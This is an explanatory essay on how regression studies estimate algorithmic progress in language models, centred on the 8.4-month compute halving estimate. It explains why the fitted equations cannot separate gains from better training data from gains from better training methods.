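# Regression estimates of algorithmic progress and the hidden contribution of training data

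## Effective compute and the unexplained remainder

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the amount of computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If a model takes months to train on a cluster of chips, training an equally capable one a few years later may take a fraction of that time on identical chips. The rate of this fall matters for forecasting AI because it affects how much models would keep improving if spending on chips levelled off, and how soon smaller groups could afford to build what only the largest companies can build today.

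Accounts of AI progress usually name three inputs: compute (the arithmetic operations a computer carries out), algorithms, and data. Hernandez and Brown (2020) open *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* with that list, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses it. Compute and the number of words in a dataset are fairly easy to count, but the contribution of algorithms is not, so researchers mostly estimate it indirectly. They gather figures on many models, calculate how much of the improvement the countable inputs explain, and attribute the rest to algorithms.

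That remainder also tends to include gains from better training data. *AI software progress*, a topic page from Epoch AI, the research group behind several of the main estimates, groups algorithms, data quality and training techniques together and notes that the combined gain is usually called "algorithmic progress". Anson Ho, a lead author of one of those estimates, wrote in an essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), that the name is probably "a bit of a misnomer". The name is still in common use, and most published figures for algorithmic progress include the contribution of data.

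### What training costs and what it buys

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next one. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out the cost per token. To make a prediction, the model puts each parameter through roughly one multiplication and one addition, which is two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, so four more. With N parameters and D training tokens, training compute is therefore

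C ≈ 6 × N × D

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared this shortcut with a fuller count for six model sizes and found it off by at most 10%. Their best-known model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

The compute lowers the model's loss. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long stretch of text and measured in nats. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of about 7.4, meaning the model is as uncertain as it would be if about seven tokens were equally likely.

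A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data quantity or compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, so long as neither data nor compute is the bottleneck. Hoffmann and colleagues then proposed the form that most later work builds on:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size N, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text D. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

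In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the first fit of the formula was wrong. They recovered 240 of the original training runs from the coloured dots of a published graph and refitted it, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. For a model of Chinchilla's dimensions, the three terms are then 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97 nats when added before rounding. Gopher, an earlier model with a similar compute budget, had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion tokens. Its terms are 1.82 + 0.05 + 0.13, or 2.00 nats.

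Two models trained with about the same compute can reach different losses because one team divided its budget better between model size and training text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, calculated that the better division reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the largest models of the time. They count this as an algorithmic improvement, although in practice the change was to train a smaller model on much more text.

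*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, a 2026 paper, calls the formula the quintessential loss model for language models but finds that it predicts poorly when fitted on small runs and applied to larger ones, with errors that grow with the gap in compute. A more basic limitation here is that D measures only the number of tokens, so a token of spam adds as much to D as a token of a good textbook.

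Differences in training text can enter only through the constants, and it is not settled how much the constants vary between datasets. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their work on web text and code and found that the best division between parameters and tokens barely changed. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a larger difference. For Gopher's compute budget, the best model has 40 billion parameters on one text collection and 73 billion on another. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the two figures come from different estimation methods, and the 40 billion figure comes from the fit that Besiroglu and colleagues later found faulty. Besiroglu and colleagues do cite separate work by Bi and colleagues in which higher-quality data lowered the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

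### From a better method to a doubling time

Loss is an awkward unit for measuring an invention. A drop of 0.03 nats may be trivial or very expensive, depending on where one starts. Researchers therefore convert improvements into compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the conversion in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the new method, and record its performance.
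2. Train a model with the same compute C, this time with the new method, and record the better performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match that better performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The result is the compute-equivalent gain. If the old method would need five times the compute to match the new one, the gain is 5. The gain can depend on the size of C, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some innovations save far more compute in big training runs than in small ones.

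Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by an efficiency factor of this kind, measured against a reference year or method. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They asked how far one would have had to scale up the models of 2012 to reach the abilities of 2018. They defined scaling up as adding compute, parameters and the extra data to go with them, with some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They therefore count more data as scaling, but do not say whether better data counts as scaling or as efficiency.

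The doubling time is how long efficiency takes to double. Suppose a team in 2022 reaches a loss of 3.0 nats with 8 × 10²⁰ operations, and another team in 2024 uses a new method to reach the same loss with 2 × 10²⁰. The second team needed a quarter of the compute, so efficiency rose by a factor of 4. That is two doublings in two years, so the doubling time is 12 months. In general, if efficiency rises by a factor G over a period t, the doubling time is t × ln 2 / ln G.

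Papers report the same rate of algorithmic progress in different units, so estimates that agree can appear to differ. For example, the best-known estimate for language models is that the compute required halves every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts this to a continuous growth rate of 0.99 per year, or a factor of about 2.7 per year, which other authors round to 3.

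The calculation in the worked example doesn't account for the data the two models were trained on. If the 2024 team had also thrown out half its web pages as junk and replaced them with better ones, the factor would still be 4 and the doubling time still 12 months. The calculation would be correct, but readers couldn't tell from it how much of the reduction in compute came from the new method.

### Reading a regression

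Clean pairs like that one are rare. Real models differ in compute, date, developer and much else at once, so researchers use regression, which fits an equation to many models together. A coefficient is the change in the outcome that goes with a one-unit change in one variable while the other variables in the equation stay fixed.

Suppose that in a regression of loss on compute and release date, each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 0.05 nats, and each later year of release lowers it by 0.10 nats at equal compute. One year is then worth two doublings of compute, so the doubling time is six months. But the regression controls only for the variables that the researcher included, and the date coefficient picks up the effect of anything else that changed from year to year.

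A fixed effect is a separate constant for each group of observations. If each developer has its own constant, for example, and one developer's models are always somewhat better than their compute would suggest, its constant absorbs that advantage and keeps it from distorting the other coefficients. Ho and colleagues do something similar by letting A and B differ between text benchmarks, so that a model does not appear worse because it was tested on harder text.

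A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that, over many repeated samples, would capture the true value 95% of the time. It narrows with the square root of the number of observations, so halving its width takes four times the data. Besiroglu and colleagues used this rule to catch the error in the original Chinchilla fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported an interval about 0.001 wide for one exponent, while Besiroglu's refit gave about 0.05. An interval fifty times narrower would require 2,500 times as many training runs, or some 600,000 in all, but the original team had probably trained fewer than 500. The error came from an optimiser that stopped too early. Even a correctly computed interval accounts only for random variation in the sample, not for anything important that the equation leaves out.

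### Productivity without a meter

Economists have faced this difficulty for decades in explaining why a country's output grows. They measure the growth of its capital and labour and estimate how much output growth those should have produced. If output grew by 3% and the measured inputs account for 2 percentage points of that, the remaining point is growth in total factor productivity, also called the Solow residual after the economist Robert Solow. Nobody observes it directly.

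Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a study of whether AI that helps with AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration, point out that estimates of algorithmic progress work in the same way. The conventional model is

capabilities = A × T

where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency (a different A from the constant in the scaling law). The capabilities index is on a scale where, without algorithmic progress, it would simply keep pace with compute. One then finds A by division. If the index rises twelvefold while compute rises fourfold, A has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues consider the plain product too simple, because of the gains that depend on scale, but the logic of subtraction carries over to more elaborate equations.

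A has the same weakness as total factor productivity in economics. If an economist counts hours worked but ignores schooling, the benefits of a better-educated workforce show up in total factor productivity. Similarly, the benefits of cleaner text show up in A when a researcher counts compute, or even tokens, but ignores what the tokens contain. One of Cunningham and colleagues' theoretical models treats data as a separate input to capabilities, alongside algorithmic efficiency and compute. The equation above leaves data out, so any contribution from data is included in A. They list separating improvements in data quality from improvements in quantity among the tasks for future work.

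### More text, better text, better use of text

"Better data" can mean several things, and the estimates treat them differently.

Data quantity is the number of tokens or images in the training set, or the number the model processes during training. For example, Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Gopher.

Data quality is how much each token or image of a given dataset improves the measured performance, with the model and the training method held fixed. Cleaner pages are the standard example. Kaplan and colleagues trained on web pages linked from Reddit, keeping only links with at least three "karma", the site's approval score, as a rough sign that somebody had found the page worthwhile. Quality depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues studied a model that its developers had trained further on a carefully cleaned collection of scientific and mathematical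 text. They estimated that the gain was equivalent to using about 5 times the compute on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67 times on mathematics.

Data efficiency is a property of the training method. It is how much performance the method extracts from a given dataset. Hernandez and Brown give an example from image recognition, in which GoogLeNet reached the accuracy of the older AlexNet after one eleventh as many passes over the same training images. Each pass took about 2.6 times as much compute, so the net compute saving was only 4.3-fold.

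Data augmentation doesn't fit neatly into any of these definitions. During training, the program flips some photographs left to right, crops others and shifts the colours, so the model rarely trains on exactly the same image twice. This could count as more data, because the model trains on many more distinct images, or equally as a better algorithm, because it takes a few lines of code and no new photographs. The answer depends on what D counts. If D is the number of stored photographs, augmentation improves performance at a fixed D and looks like data efficiency, but if D includes every altered copy, it looks like more data.

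The literature has no common rule for such cases. Davidson and colleagues include under "data enhancements" a method in which a model writes its own programming puzzles, a checker discards the wrong solutions, and the model trains on the rest. Ho's essay for Epoch AI counts both filtering training data and a new way of encoding word order as software innovations. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a paper from July 2026, uses a single coefficient for algorithmic and data progress combined, for simplicity.

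A regression that includes D has a variable for the amount of training text but none for its quality, so other terms absorb the effect of cleaner text. Release date is the obvious candidate if later models were trained on cleaner text. If the largest datasets were also the cleanest, some of the gain would be attributed to D instead, and if only a few developers had good data, a developer's fixed effect could absorb it.

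## The language-model regression behind the eight-month halving time

The 8.4-month figure comes from a regression that Ho and colleagues published in March 2024 and revised for the NeurIPS conference later that year. Many researchers have since built on it or disputed it. The regression covers language models released between 2012 and 2023, so its estimate is now historical. It includes only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out gains from later stages of training.

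### The models in the sample

Ho and colleagues collected about 410 language models from 226 papers. To use a model, they needed its perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training set size, and about 231 models had all four.

The perplexities come from three tests. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 consist of Wikipedia articles and share the same test text, but WikiText-103 has a much larger training set and vocabulary. Penn Treebank is an older collection of newspaper text. Researchers have reported results on these tests for so long that one can compare a recurrent network from 2012 with a transformer such as GPT-3. A recurrent network processes one word at a time and keeps a running memory of what came before. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and now used in most language models, relates all the words in a passage to one another directly. The sample contains 103 transformers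 and 127 other models, mainly recurrent networks.

Models from one paper tend to share methods and quirks, so counting them all as independent would make the results look more certain than they are. The main analysis therefore keeps at most three models per paper, which removes about 50 more. The team also left out several unusual kinds of model, including distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Excluding these removes one way for better data to affect the estimate, but models trained on better-filtered text stayed in.

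Most of these models are small by recent standards. Of those with known training compute, about 80% used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² operations, far fewer than Chinchilla used.

### Turning release dates into doubling times

The regression starts from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, and adds the release date. The idea is that better methods make a model perform as if it had more parameters, or as if it had trained on more text, than it really did. Ho and colleagues call these imaginary larger quantities effective parameters and effective data, and assume that both grow exponentially:

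N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates. Putting N_eff and D_eff into the scaling law in place of N and D gives

L = E + (A / N^α_param) × e^(−α_year × t) + (B / D^β_data) × e^(−β_year × t)

α_param and β_data now denote the two exponents of the scaling law. The new coefficients, α_year and β_year, set how fast each part of the loss shrinks per year when N and D are fixed. Since α_year = α_param × g_N and β_year = β_data × g_D, dividing each yearly coefficient by its exponent gives the growth rates g_N and g_D.

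Effective data has doubled when e^(g_D × t) reaches 2, and the same goes for effective parameters. The doubling times are therefore

T_D = (β_data / β_year) × ln 2

T_N = (α_param / α_year) × ln 2

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute is roughly 6 × N_eff × D_eff, and its growth rate is g_N + g_D. A doubling time is ln 2 divided by a growth rate, which means that the reciprocals of the doubling times add up:

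1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

In the version of the equation that Ho and colleagues preferred, A and B differ from benchmark to benchmark. They call A and B "dataset specific constants", but "dataset" here means one of the three benchmarks, not the training text. Two models tested on WikiText-103 share the same A and B even if one learned from edited articles and the other from unfiltered web pages. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate improvements in the training text from improvements in how models use it.

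The preferred version also sets E, the loss of a perfect predictor, to zero, because the sample was too noisy to estimate it. Including E changed the doubling time only slightly, to 8.8 months.

### What the coefficients imply

The two versions of the study report these coefficients, with 95% intervals for the first and 90% intervals for the second:

| Coefficient | Effect on loss | March 2024 | Conference version |
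|---|---|---|---|
| α_param | More parameters | 0.068 (0.045 to 0.127) | 0.083 (0.058 to 0.102) |
| α_year | A later date, parameter side | 0.004 (−0.058 to 0.032) | −0.001 (−0.032 to 0.017) |
| β_data | More training text | 0.040 (0.023 to 0.062) | 0.030 (0.020 to 0.050) |
| β_year | A later date, data side | 0.036 (−0.002 to 0.080) | 0.038 (0.017 to 0.082) |

With the March figures, doubling the training set shrinks the data term of the loss by about 2.7%, and one year of progress shrinks it by about 3.5%. A year of progress therefore has the same effect as about 1.3 doublings of the dataset. The formula gives T_D = (0.040 / 0.036) × ln 2 = 0.77 years, or about 9 months.

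Progress on the parameter side is much slower. Doubling the number of parameters shrinks the parameter term by about 4.6%, but a year of progress shrinks it by only 0.4%, so T_N = (0.068 / 0.004) × ln 2, or nearly 12 years. Together the two sides give about 1.38 doublings of effective compute per year, or one every 8.7 months. The published median of 8.4 months differs slightly because it comes from refitting the equation many times to resampled data.

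By these point estimates, effective data grew at a rate of 0.90 per year and effective parameters at 0.06, so data accounted for about 94% of the growth in efficiency. But neither yearly coefficient is statistically significant, since both 95% intervals include zero. Only the combined rate is reasonably well determined, because when one coefficient comes out high, the other tends to come out low. Ho himself calls the split "pretty weak evidence" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He reports that small changes to the optimisation setup, the procedure for finding the best-fitting coefficients, sometimes shifted most of the gains from data to parameters, while the overall rate for compute was much more stable.

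The corrected coefficients give an even more lopsided split. Since α_year is slightly negative, parameter efficiency would have got slightly worse over the decade, and the data side would account for a little over 100% of the progress. The interval for α_year is wide, so the negative value is probably noise.

Both exponents are also far lower than the 0.348 and 0.366 that Besiroglu and colleagues found for training runs with a single method. Ho and colleagues think the range of compute in their sample is a likely reason. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) treats the gap as a possible sign of bias.

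### Choosing among ninety equations

Ho and colleagues chose their preferred equation from 15 candidates. They fitted each one with six strengths of a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, which makes 90 combinations. Some candidates allow progress only in the use of parameters or only in the use of data. Others give transformers their own exponents or let the exponents change over time.

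The team compared the candidate equations by leave-one-out cross-validation: they removed one language model from the sample, fitted each equation to the rest, predicted the missing model's loss, and repeated this for every model. In the March version, the preferred equation had a mean squared error of 0.0486, against 0.0485 for the best. They chose the preferred equation because it has fewer coefficients and gives one rate of progress instead of a separate rate for each benchmark. It accounts for about 91% of the variation in loss among the held-out models.

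The regression's errors are good evidence that something other than size improved, but much weaker evidence of what improved. In the conference version, adding yearly terms to the equation reduces its error from about 0.063 to about 0.047. With the best penalty for each form, Ho and colleagues report an error of 0.0467 when progress acts only on data, 0.0461 when it acts only on parameters, and 0.0468 when it acts on both. An equation that attributes all progress to better use of parameters therefore fits this sample about as well as one that attributes it all to better use of data.

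An error of 0.047 also means that the equation's prediction of a model's loss is typically off by about 0.22 nats. A year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, which lowers loss by roughly 0.1 nats. The prediction for a single model is therefore typically off by about two years of progress, so the trend is visible only across many models.

One rejected form used total compute in place of separate terms for parameters and data, and it gave much shorter doubling times of 1 to 5 months. Ho and colleagues objected that it would predict the same performance for a model with one parameter trained on 10²⁴ tokens as for a model with a trillion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. They also found that it predicted very badly, with an error of 0.72. The first objection still holds, but the second looks weaker after the corrections, which reduced the error to about 0.055, lower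 than that of the equations with no algorithmic progress.

### Why there are two intervals

To measure uncertainty, the team used bootstrapping. They drew 100 random resamples of their data, in which some models appear more than once and others not at all, and refitted the equation to each. They also pooled the results of different equations, to allow for the possibility that the preferred one is wrong. The resulting halving times, in months, are:

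| Version | Equations | Median | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Preferred equation | 8.4 | not given | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| March 2024 | Ten best combinations | 7.8 | not given | 1.5 to 17.6 |
| Conference | Preferred equation | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 | 2.4 to 14.8 |
| Conference | Pool of different forms | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 | 0.9 to 24.6 |

People usually quote the interval for the halving time as either 5 to 14 months, from Epoch AI's summary of the study, or 2 to 22 months, from the conference abstract by Ho and colleagues. The earlier range is a 95% interval for a single equation and the later one is a 90% interval for a pool of equations, so the wider range doesn't mean that the uncertainty more than doubled between the two versions. For the preferred equation alone, the 95% interval widened only from 4.5–14.3 months to 2.4–14.8.

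Between the two versions, Ho and colleagues rechecked their data and corrected errors, which moved the preferred equation's estimate from 8.4 months to 6.1. They also changed which fits they pooled. The first version pooled the ten best combinations of equation and penalty, which could include the same equation several times, while the second pooled one fit from each equation to better represent the disagreement between equations. The abstract still gives a halving time of approximately 8 months, which fits the pooled median of 7.5 but not the preferred equation's 6.1.

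The range of 2 to 22 months is very wide. With a halving time of 22 months, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 1.5 per year, and with one of 2 months, by a factor of 64. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives the estimate as 3-fold per year, with a range of 1.5 to 64, and adds that Whitfill later found a bug in the code that did not change the numbers much. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an account of small training experiments, compares its own estimate of 1.57-fold per year with the figure of 3.

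### Does rereading count as more data?

In the main analysis, D is the number of tokens in the stored training set. But many models make more than one pass, or epoch, through their training set, and some papers in the sample report between 100 and 1,000 epochs. A model that makes 100 passes has the same D as one that makes a single pass over the same data, although it uses 100 times the compute. Any benefit from the extra passes can then look like better use of data.

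Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with D as the number of tokens seen, which is the dataset size times the number of epochs. They also tried a version in which repeated tokens count for less and less, since earlier work had found that the benefit drops sharply after about four epochs. For roughly 90 to 100 models they didn't know the number of epochs, so they either dropped these models or assumed a single pass. The median halving times, with 95% intervals, are in months:

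| Meaning of D | March 2024 | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Stored tokens | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.6 to 14.8) |
| Tokens seen, unknown models dropped | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) |
| Tokens seen, one pass assumed | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
| Diminishing returns, unknown models dropped | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) |
| Diminishing returns, one pass assumed | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |

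In March the team concluded that their result was robust to the definition of D. The corrected figures support that conclusion less well. The intervals still overlap, but the medians range from 1.7 to 6.1 months, and the interval for one definition includes negative values, so under that definition the sample shows no statistically significant progress. In the conference version, Ho and colleagues describe the estimates as highly noisy. They suspect that assuming a single pass over the data was a poor choice, and they doubt that the hundredth pass should count as much as the first.

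As a second check, Ho and colleagues looked at what the models had trained on. About 85% had trained on the training portion of the relevant benchmark but not on its test text. About 2% had trained on neither, and the rest had trained on both, so they had already seen the text used to test them. Keeping only the 85% gave a halving time of 5.7 months, close to the 6.1 months for the full sample. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the models that had seen the test text. The check doesn't hold the training text constant, because a model that trained on the WikiText training set may also have trained on a lot of other text.

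Other checks concern how researchers measure perplexity. Adjusting for each benchmark's vocabulary size gave a halving time of 8.0 months in the first version and 5.5 in the second. Ho and colleagues argue that perplexity fell too quickly, by 10% a year, for changes in testing practice to explain. That seems right for gradual changes, but a single large change could distort part of the trend. For example, switching from whole words to pieces of words cut the perplexity of one otherwise unchanged recurrent network by about 30%, as much as three or four years of progress. Context length, the amount of preceding text a model can use, also grew over the period. The team roughly estimates that the yearly benefit of longer contexts is 10% to 60% of the yearly benefit they attribute to algorithms. They count longer contexts as algorithmic progress, so by their definition this does not inflate the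 estimate.

### The 22,000-fold gain

Ho and colleagues extrapolate that better algorithms improved performance between 2014 and 2023 by the same amount as 22,000 times more compute would have. This is the study's most quoted number after the halving time. They start in 2014 because the earliest model in the sample with known training compute is from that year.

A 22,000-fold gain over nine years is about 14.4 doublings, or one every 7.5 months. This figure is based on the pooled estimate. A halving time of 8.4 months would give only about 7,400-fold over the same period, because small differences in the rate compound. At 6.1 months, the preferred estimate from the corrected data, the gain would be over 200,000-fold, and at 22 months it would be about 30-fold.

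The team did not observe a 22,000-fold saving directly, and no pair of models in the sample shows even a 10,000-fold one. They consider this unsurprising, since a direct comparison would need an early model trained with an enormous amount of compute, which early researchers did not have. But they also warn that the calculation treats a gain as equally large at every scale, although some innovations help only large models and others help only small ones.

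Ho and colleagues also made more direct comparisons over shorter periods, measuring how fast training compute fell among models that reached about the same perplexity in different years. In the corrected data, compute halved every 11.7 months for models at the level of Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, and every 16.6 months for models at the level of one called ALiBi. Both halving times are longer than the regression's median but within the pooled interval. Each comparison uses only a handful of models, and in the March version the results ranged from 5.9 to 14.9 months depending on the reference model.

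*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to explain the 22,000-fold gain, but dates it from 2012 to 2023. The same gain over eleven years instead of nine would mean a halving time of about nine months.

### How much was scale and how much was method

Ho and colleagues estimate that physical compute has grown about a million-fold since 2014, faster than efficiency, so effective compute has grown by a factor of about 22 billion. Physical compute accounts for roughly three-fifths of that growth on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally.

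They also estimated the transformer's advantage in the sample by adding a factor to the equation that lowers a transformer's predicted loss by a fixed percentage, which they estimated at 4.6%. At the scale of the largest models of the time, another architecture would have needed about 7.2 times the compute to match it, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. With the corrected data, the figure is 9.6 times. Either way, the transformer accounts for about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress. They separately measured one other innovation, Chinchilla's better division of compute between parameters and text. Its estimated compute saving fell in the revision from up to 4-fold to between 1.25-fold and 1.6-fold. Most of the estimated gain therefore comes from neither innovation, and the regression cannot break it down further.

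Effective compute is one way to divide the credit. Another is to measure how much each factor lowered perplexity, but the result depends on the order in which one adds the factors. Suppose scaling up alone would lower perplexity by 40 points, better methods alone by 20, and both together by 50. If scale is added first, it gets 40 points and methods get 10. If methods are added first, they get 20 and scale gets 30. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages over the possible orders, giving 35 points to scale and 15 to methods.

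Ho and colleagues applied this to pairs of models, dividing the improvement among four factors. Between a recurrent network from 2012 and GPT-3, they attribute 49% of the improvement to more parameters, 32% to more training text, 17% to data efficiency and 2% to parameter efficiency. Between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, data and parameter efficiency together account for only about 7%. Overall, they attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement to scaling and 5% to 40% to algorithms, whose share fell over time as budgets grew.

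The scaling share includes the benefit of larger datasets as well as larger models. Better datasets have no separate share, and their benefit mostly falls under data efficiency, which counts here as algorithms. The split between data efficiency and parameter efficiency also depends on the yearly coefficients, so it shares their weakness. In the conference version, Ho and colleagues drop parameter efficiency from the results because it is almost always 0%, and describe the remaining shares as illustrative only.

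## Why the fitted equation cannot tell better data from better use of data

Almost all the progress in the fitted equation is on the data side. This could mean that the training text improved, or that models got better at learning from the same text. The yearly coefficient β_year covers both possibilities, and no other coefficient separates them.

### The argument

Let q(t) be the quality of the training text at date t, and u(t) the data efficiency of the training method, with both equal to 1 at the reference date. Effective data is then

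D_eff = D × q(t) × u(t)

If either q or u is 3, each token has the same effect as three tokens from the reference date. The gain comes from better text in the case of q, and from a method that gets more out of each token in the case of u. Whitfill replaces q and u with a single productivity factor, which is all the regression can estimate.

The argument has three premises:

1. The quality of the text and the efficiency of the method affect the loss only through D_eff.
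2. For each model, the researcher knows the loss, the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the date, but neither q nor u.
3. Both q and u grow exponentially, at yearly rates g_q and g_u.

The yearly growth rate of effective data at a fixed number of tokens, g_D, is therefore g_q + g_u. With the March 2024 coefficients, g_D is 0.90. All of that could come from better text, or all of it from better methods, or 0.45 from each. If the text got worse, the split could even be −0.20 from text and 1.10 from methods. Every one of these splits predicts the same loss for every model in the sample, so cross-validation gives no reason to prefer one over another.

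The third premise is only for convenience. The loss would still depend only on the product of q and u if they moved in jumps or differed between developers. A researcher could get separate estimates by assuming that the two grow differently, for example that quality rises linearly while data efficiency rises exponentially, but the split would then come from that assumption and not from the models.

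### Two histories with the same losses

Suppose that in two histories, every model trains on 10 billion tokens, parameter efficiency never changes, and effective data doubles every nine months. All the progress comes from better text in the first history and from better methods in the second. The last column uses the March estimate of 0.040 for β_data.

| Year | Better text only | Better methods only | Effective tokens | Data term of the loss |
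|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | q = 1, u = 1 | q = 1, u = 1 | 10 billion | 100% |
| 1 | q = 2.5, u = 1 | q = 1, u = 2.5 | 25 billion | 96.4% |
| 2 | q = 6.3, u = 1 | q = 1, u = 6.3 | 63 billion | 92.9% |
| 3 | q = 16, u = 1 | q = 1, u = 16 | 160 billion | 89.5% |

The losses are identical in every year. So is the doubling time, which is nine months in both histories.

The two histories differ in what a newcomer would need to match the leaders. In the first, the year-3 text would be enough, even with three-year-old code. In the second, the year-3 text would be no better than older text, and the newcomer would need the new methods.

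An experimenter could find out which history was real by training the old method on the new text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports small experiments of this sort, in which better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 between 2019 and 2025, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The regression can't make this comparison because it has no variable for the text each model was trained on. Adding another thousand models with the same four facts about each would narrow the interval around g_D, but it would not help estimate g_q or g_u.

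Statisticians call a parameter identified if unlimited observations would determine its value. Here g_D is identified, but g_q and g_u are not. *Structural and practical identifiability of contrast transport models for DCE-MRI*, a paper on medical imaging, distinguishes this kind of failure, which comes from the structure of the equation, from the ordinary difficulty of estimating a parameter precisely. Better observations cannot fix a structural failure.

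The unstable split between parameter progress and data progress is an ordinary estimation problem. The coefficients α_year and β_year act on different terms of the loss, so they affect the predicted loss in slightly different ways, and a much larger or cleaner sample could in principle make it possible to estimate both precisely.

Ho and colleagues list this problem among their study's limitations. They say their compute savings reflect improvements in both algorithms and data quality, and they leave it to future research to determine how much each contributed.

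One remedy is to measure data quality and add it to the equation. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) does this with a quality score Q, which changes the data term to B/(D^β × Q^γ). But the historical models in the sample have no such scores.

### What the halving time assumes about datasets

Even as a combined rate for methods and text, the halving time depends on several assumptions about the text:

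- A token counts the same whichever text collection, or corpus, it comes from.
- Quality rises smoothly with the date, and equally for every developer.
- Better text works exactly like more text. It changes neither the exponents nor the minimum loss E.
- Training text does not become more similar to the test text over time.

Tokens from different corpora are not interchangeable. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites models that Nvidia trained with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens each. Their average score on ten tasks was 60.1 with one web corpus, 57.0 with a second and 53.2 with a third. This spread of about 7 points is larger than the gain from the architectural change that the paper studies.

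The same work describes models that were trained on a fact in identical words as many as 100 times and often still couldn't use it to answer questions. Models could use the fact when the training text stated it in varied ways.

Differences in corpus quality do limited harm to the regression if they are random. Two models with the same N, D and date get the same predicted loss, and the difference between their corpora becomes part of the error, which is large anyway. The harm is greater if better corpora also tend to be larger, because the estimated effect of quantity then includes some of the effect of quality.

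The assumption that quality rises equally for everyone is false. Whitfill calls it "hard to believe if taken literally", because it would mean that no company had better methods than another, or than academic researchers, in the same year. Ho also writes in his essay for Epoch AI that some labs have better algorithms and data than others. The assumption can still serve as an average, with individual developers above or below the trend, but that average could be biased if developers above the trend choose different amounts of compute or data.

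Smooth improvement in data quality is also doubtful. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares corpora from successive years on mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. The Pile, a large and varied collection, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, which consists of web pages that Reddit users had voted up. This is probably because The Pile's patents, computer code and parliamentary debates help little with everyday questions in English. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because estimating it involves extrapolation, but a newer corpus is evidently not always better for a given test.

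Ho and colleagues tested whether the overall rate of progress changed abruptly by allowing it to differ before and after the start of a chosen year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They warn that the sample is too small to detect modest changes. Even with a larger sample, the test would apply only to the product q × u. If text quality fell for two years while methods improved unusually fast, the overall rate could look steady.

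### Does better text work like more text?

In the equation, better text only increases effective data, so doubling the quality of a corpus has the same effect as doubling its length.

This could fail if better text changed the exponents, so that loss fell faster as models grew. Ho and colleagues tried an equation with progress only in the exponents, and it predicted held-out models about as badly as one with no progress at all. When they allowed progress in both the exponents and the usual yearly coefficients, the coefficients accounted for nearly all of it, so they judged the change in exponents negligible. That is reasonable evidence against a general drift in the exponents. But their exponents depend on the date and not on the corpus, so the test can't show whether two corpora from the same year have different exponents.

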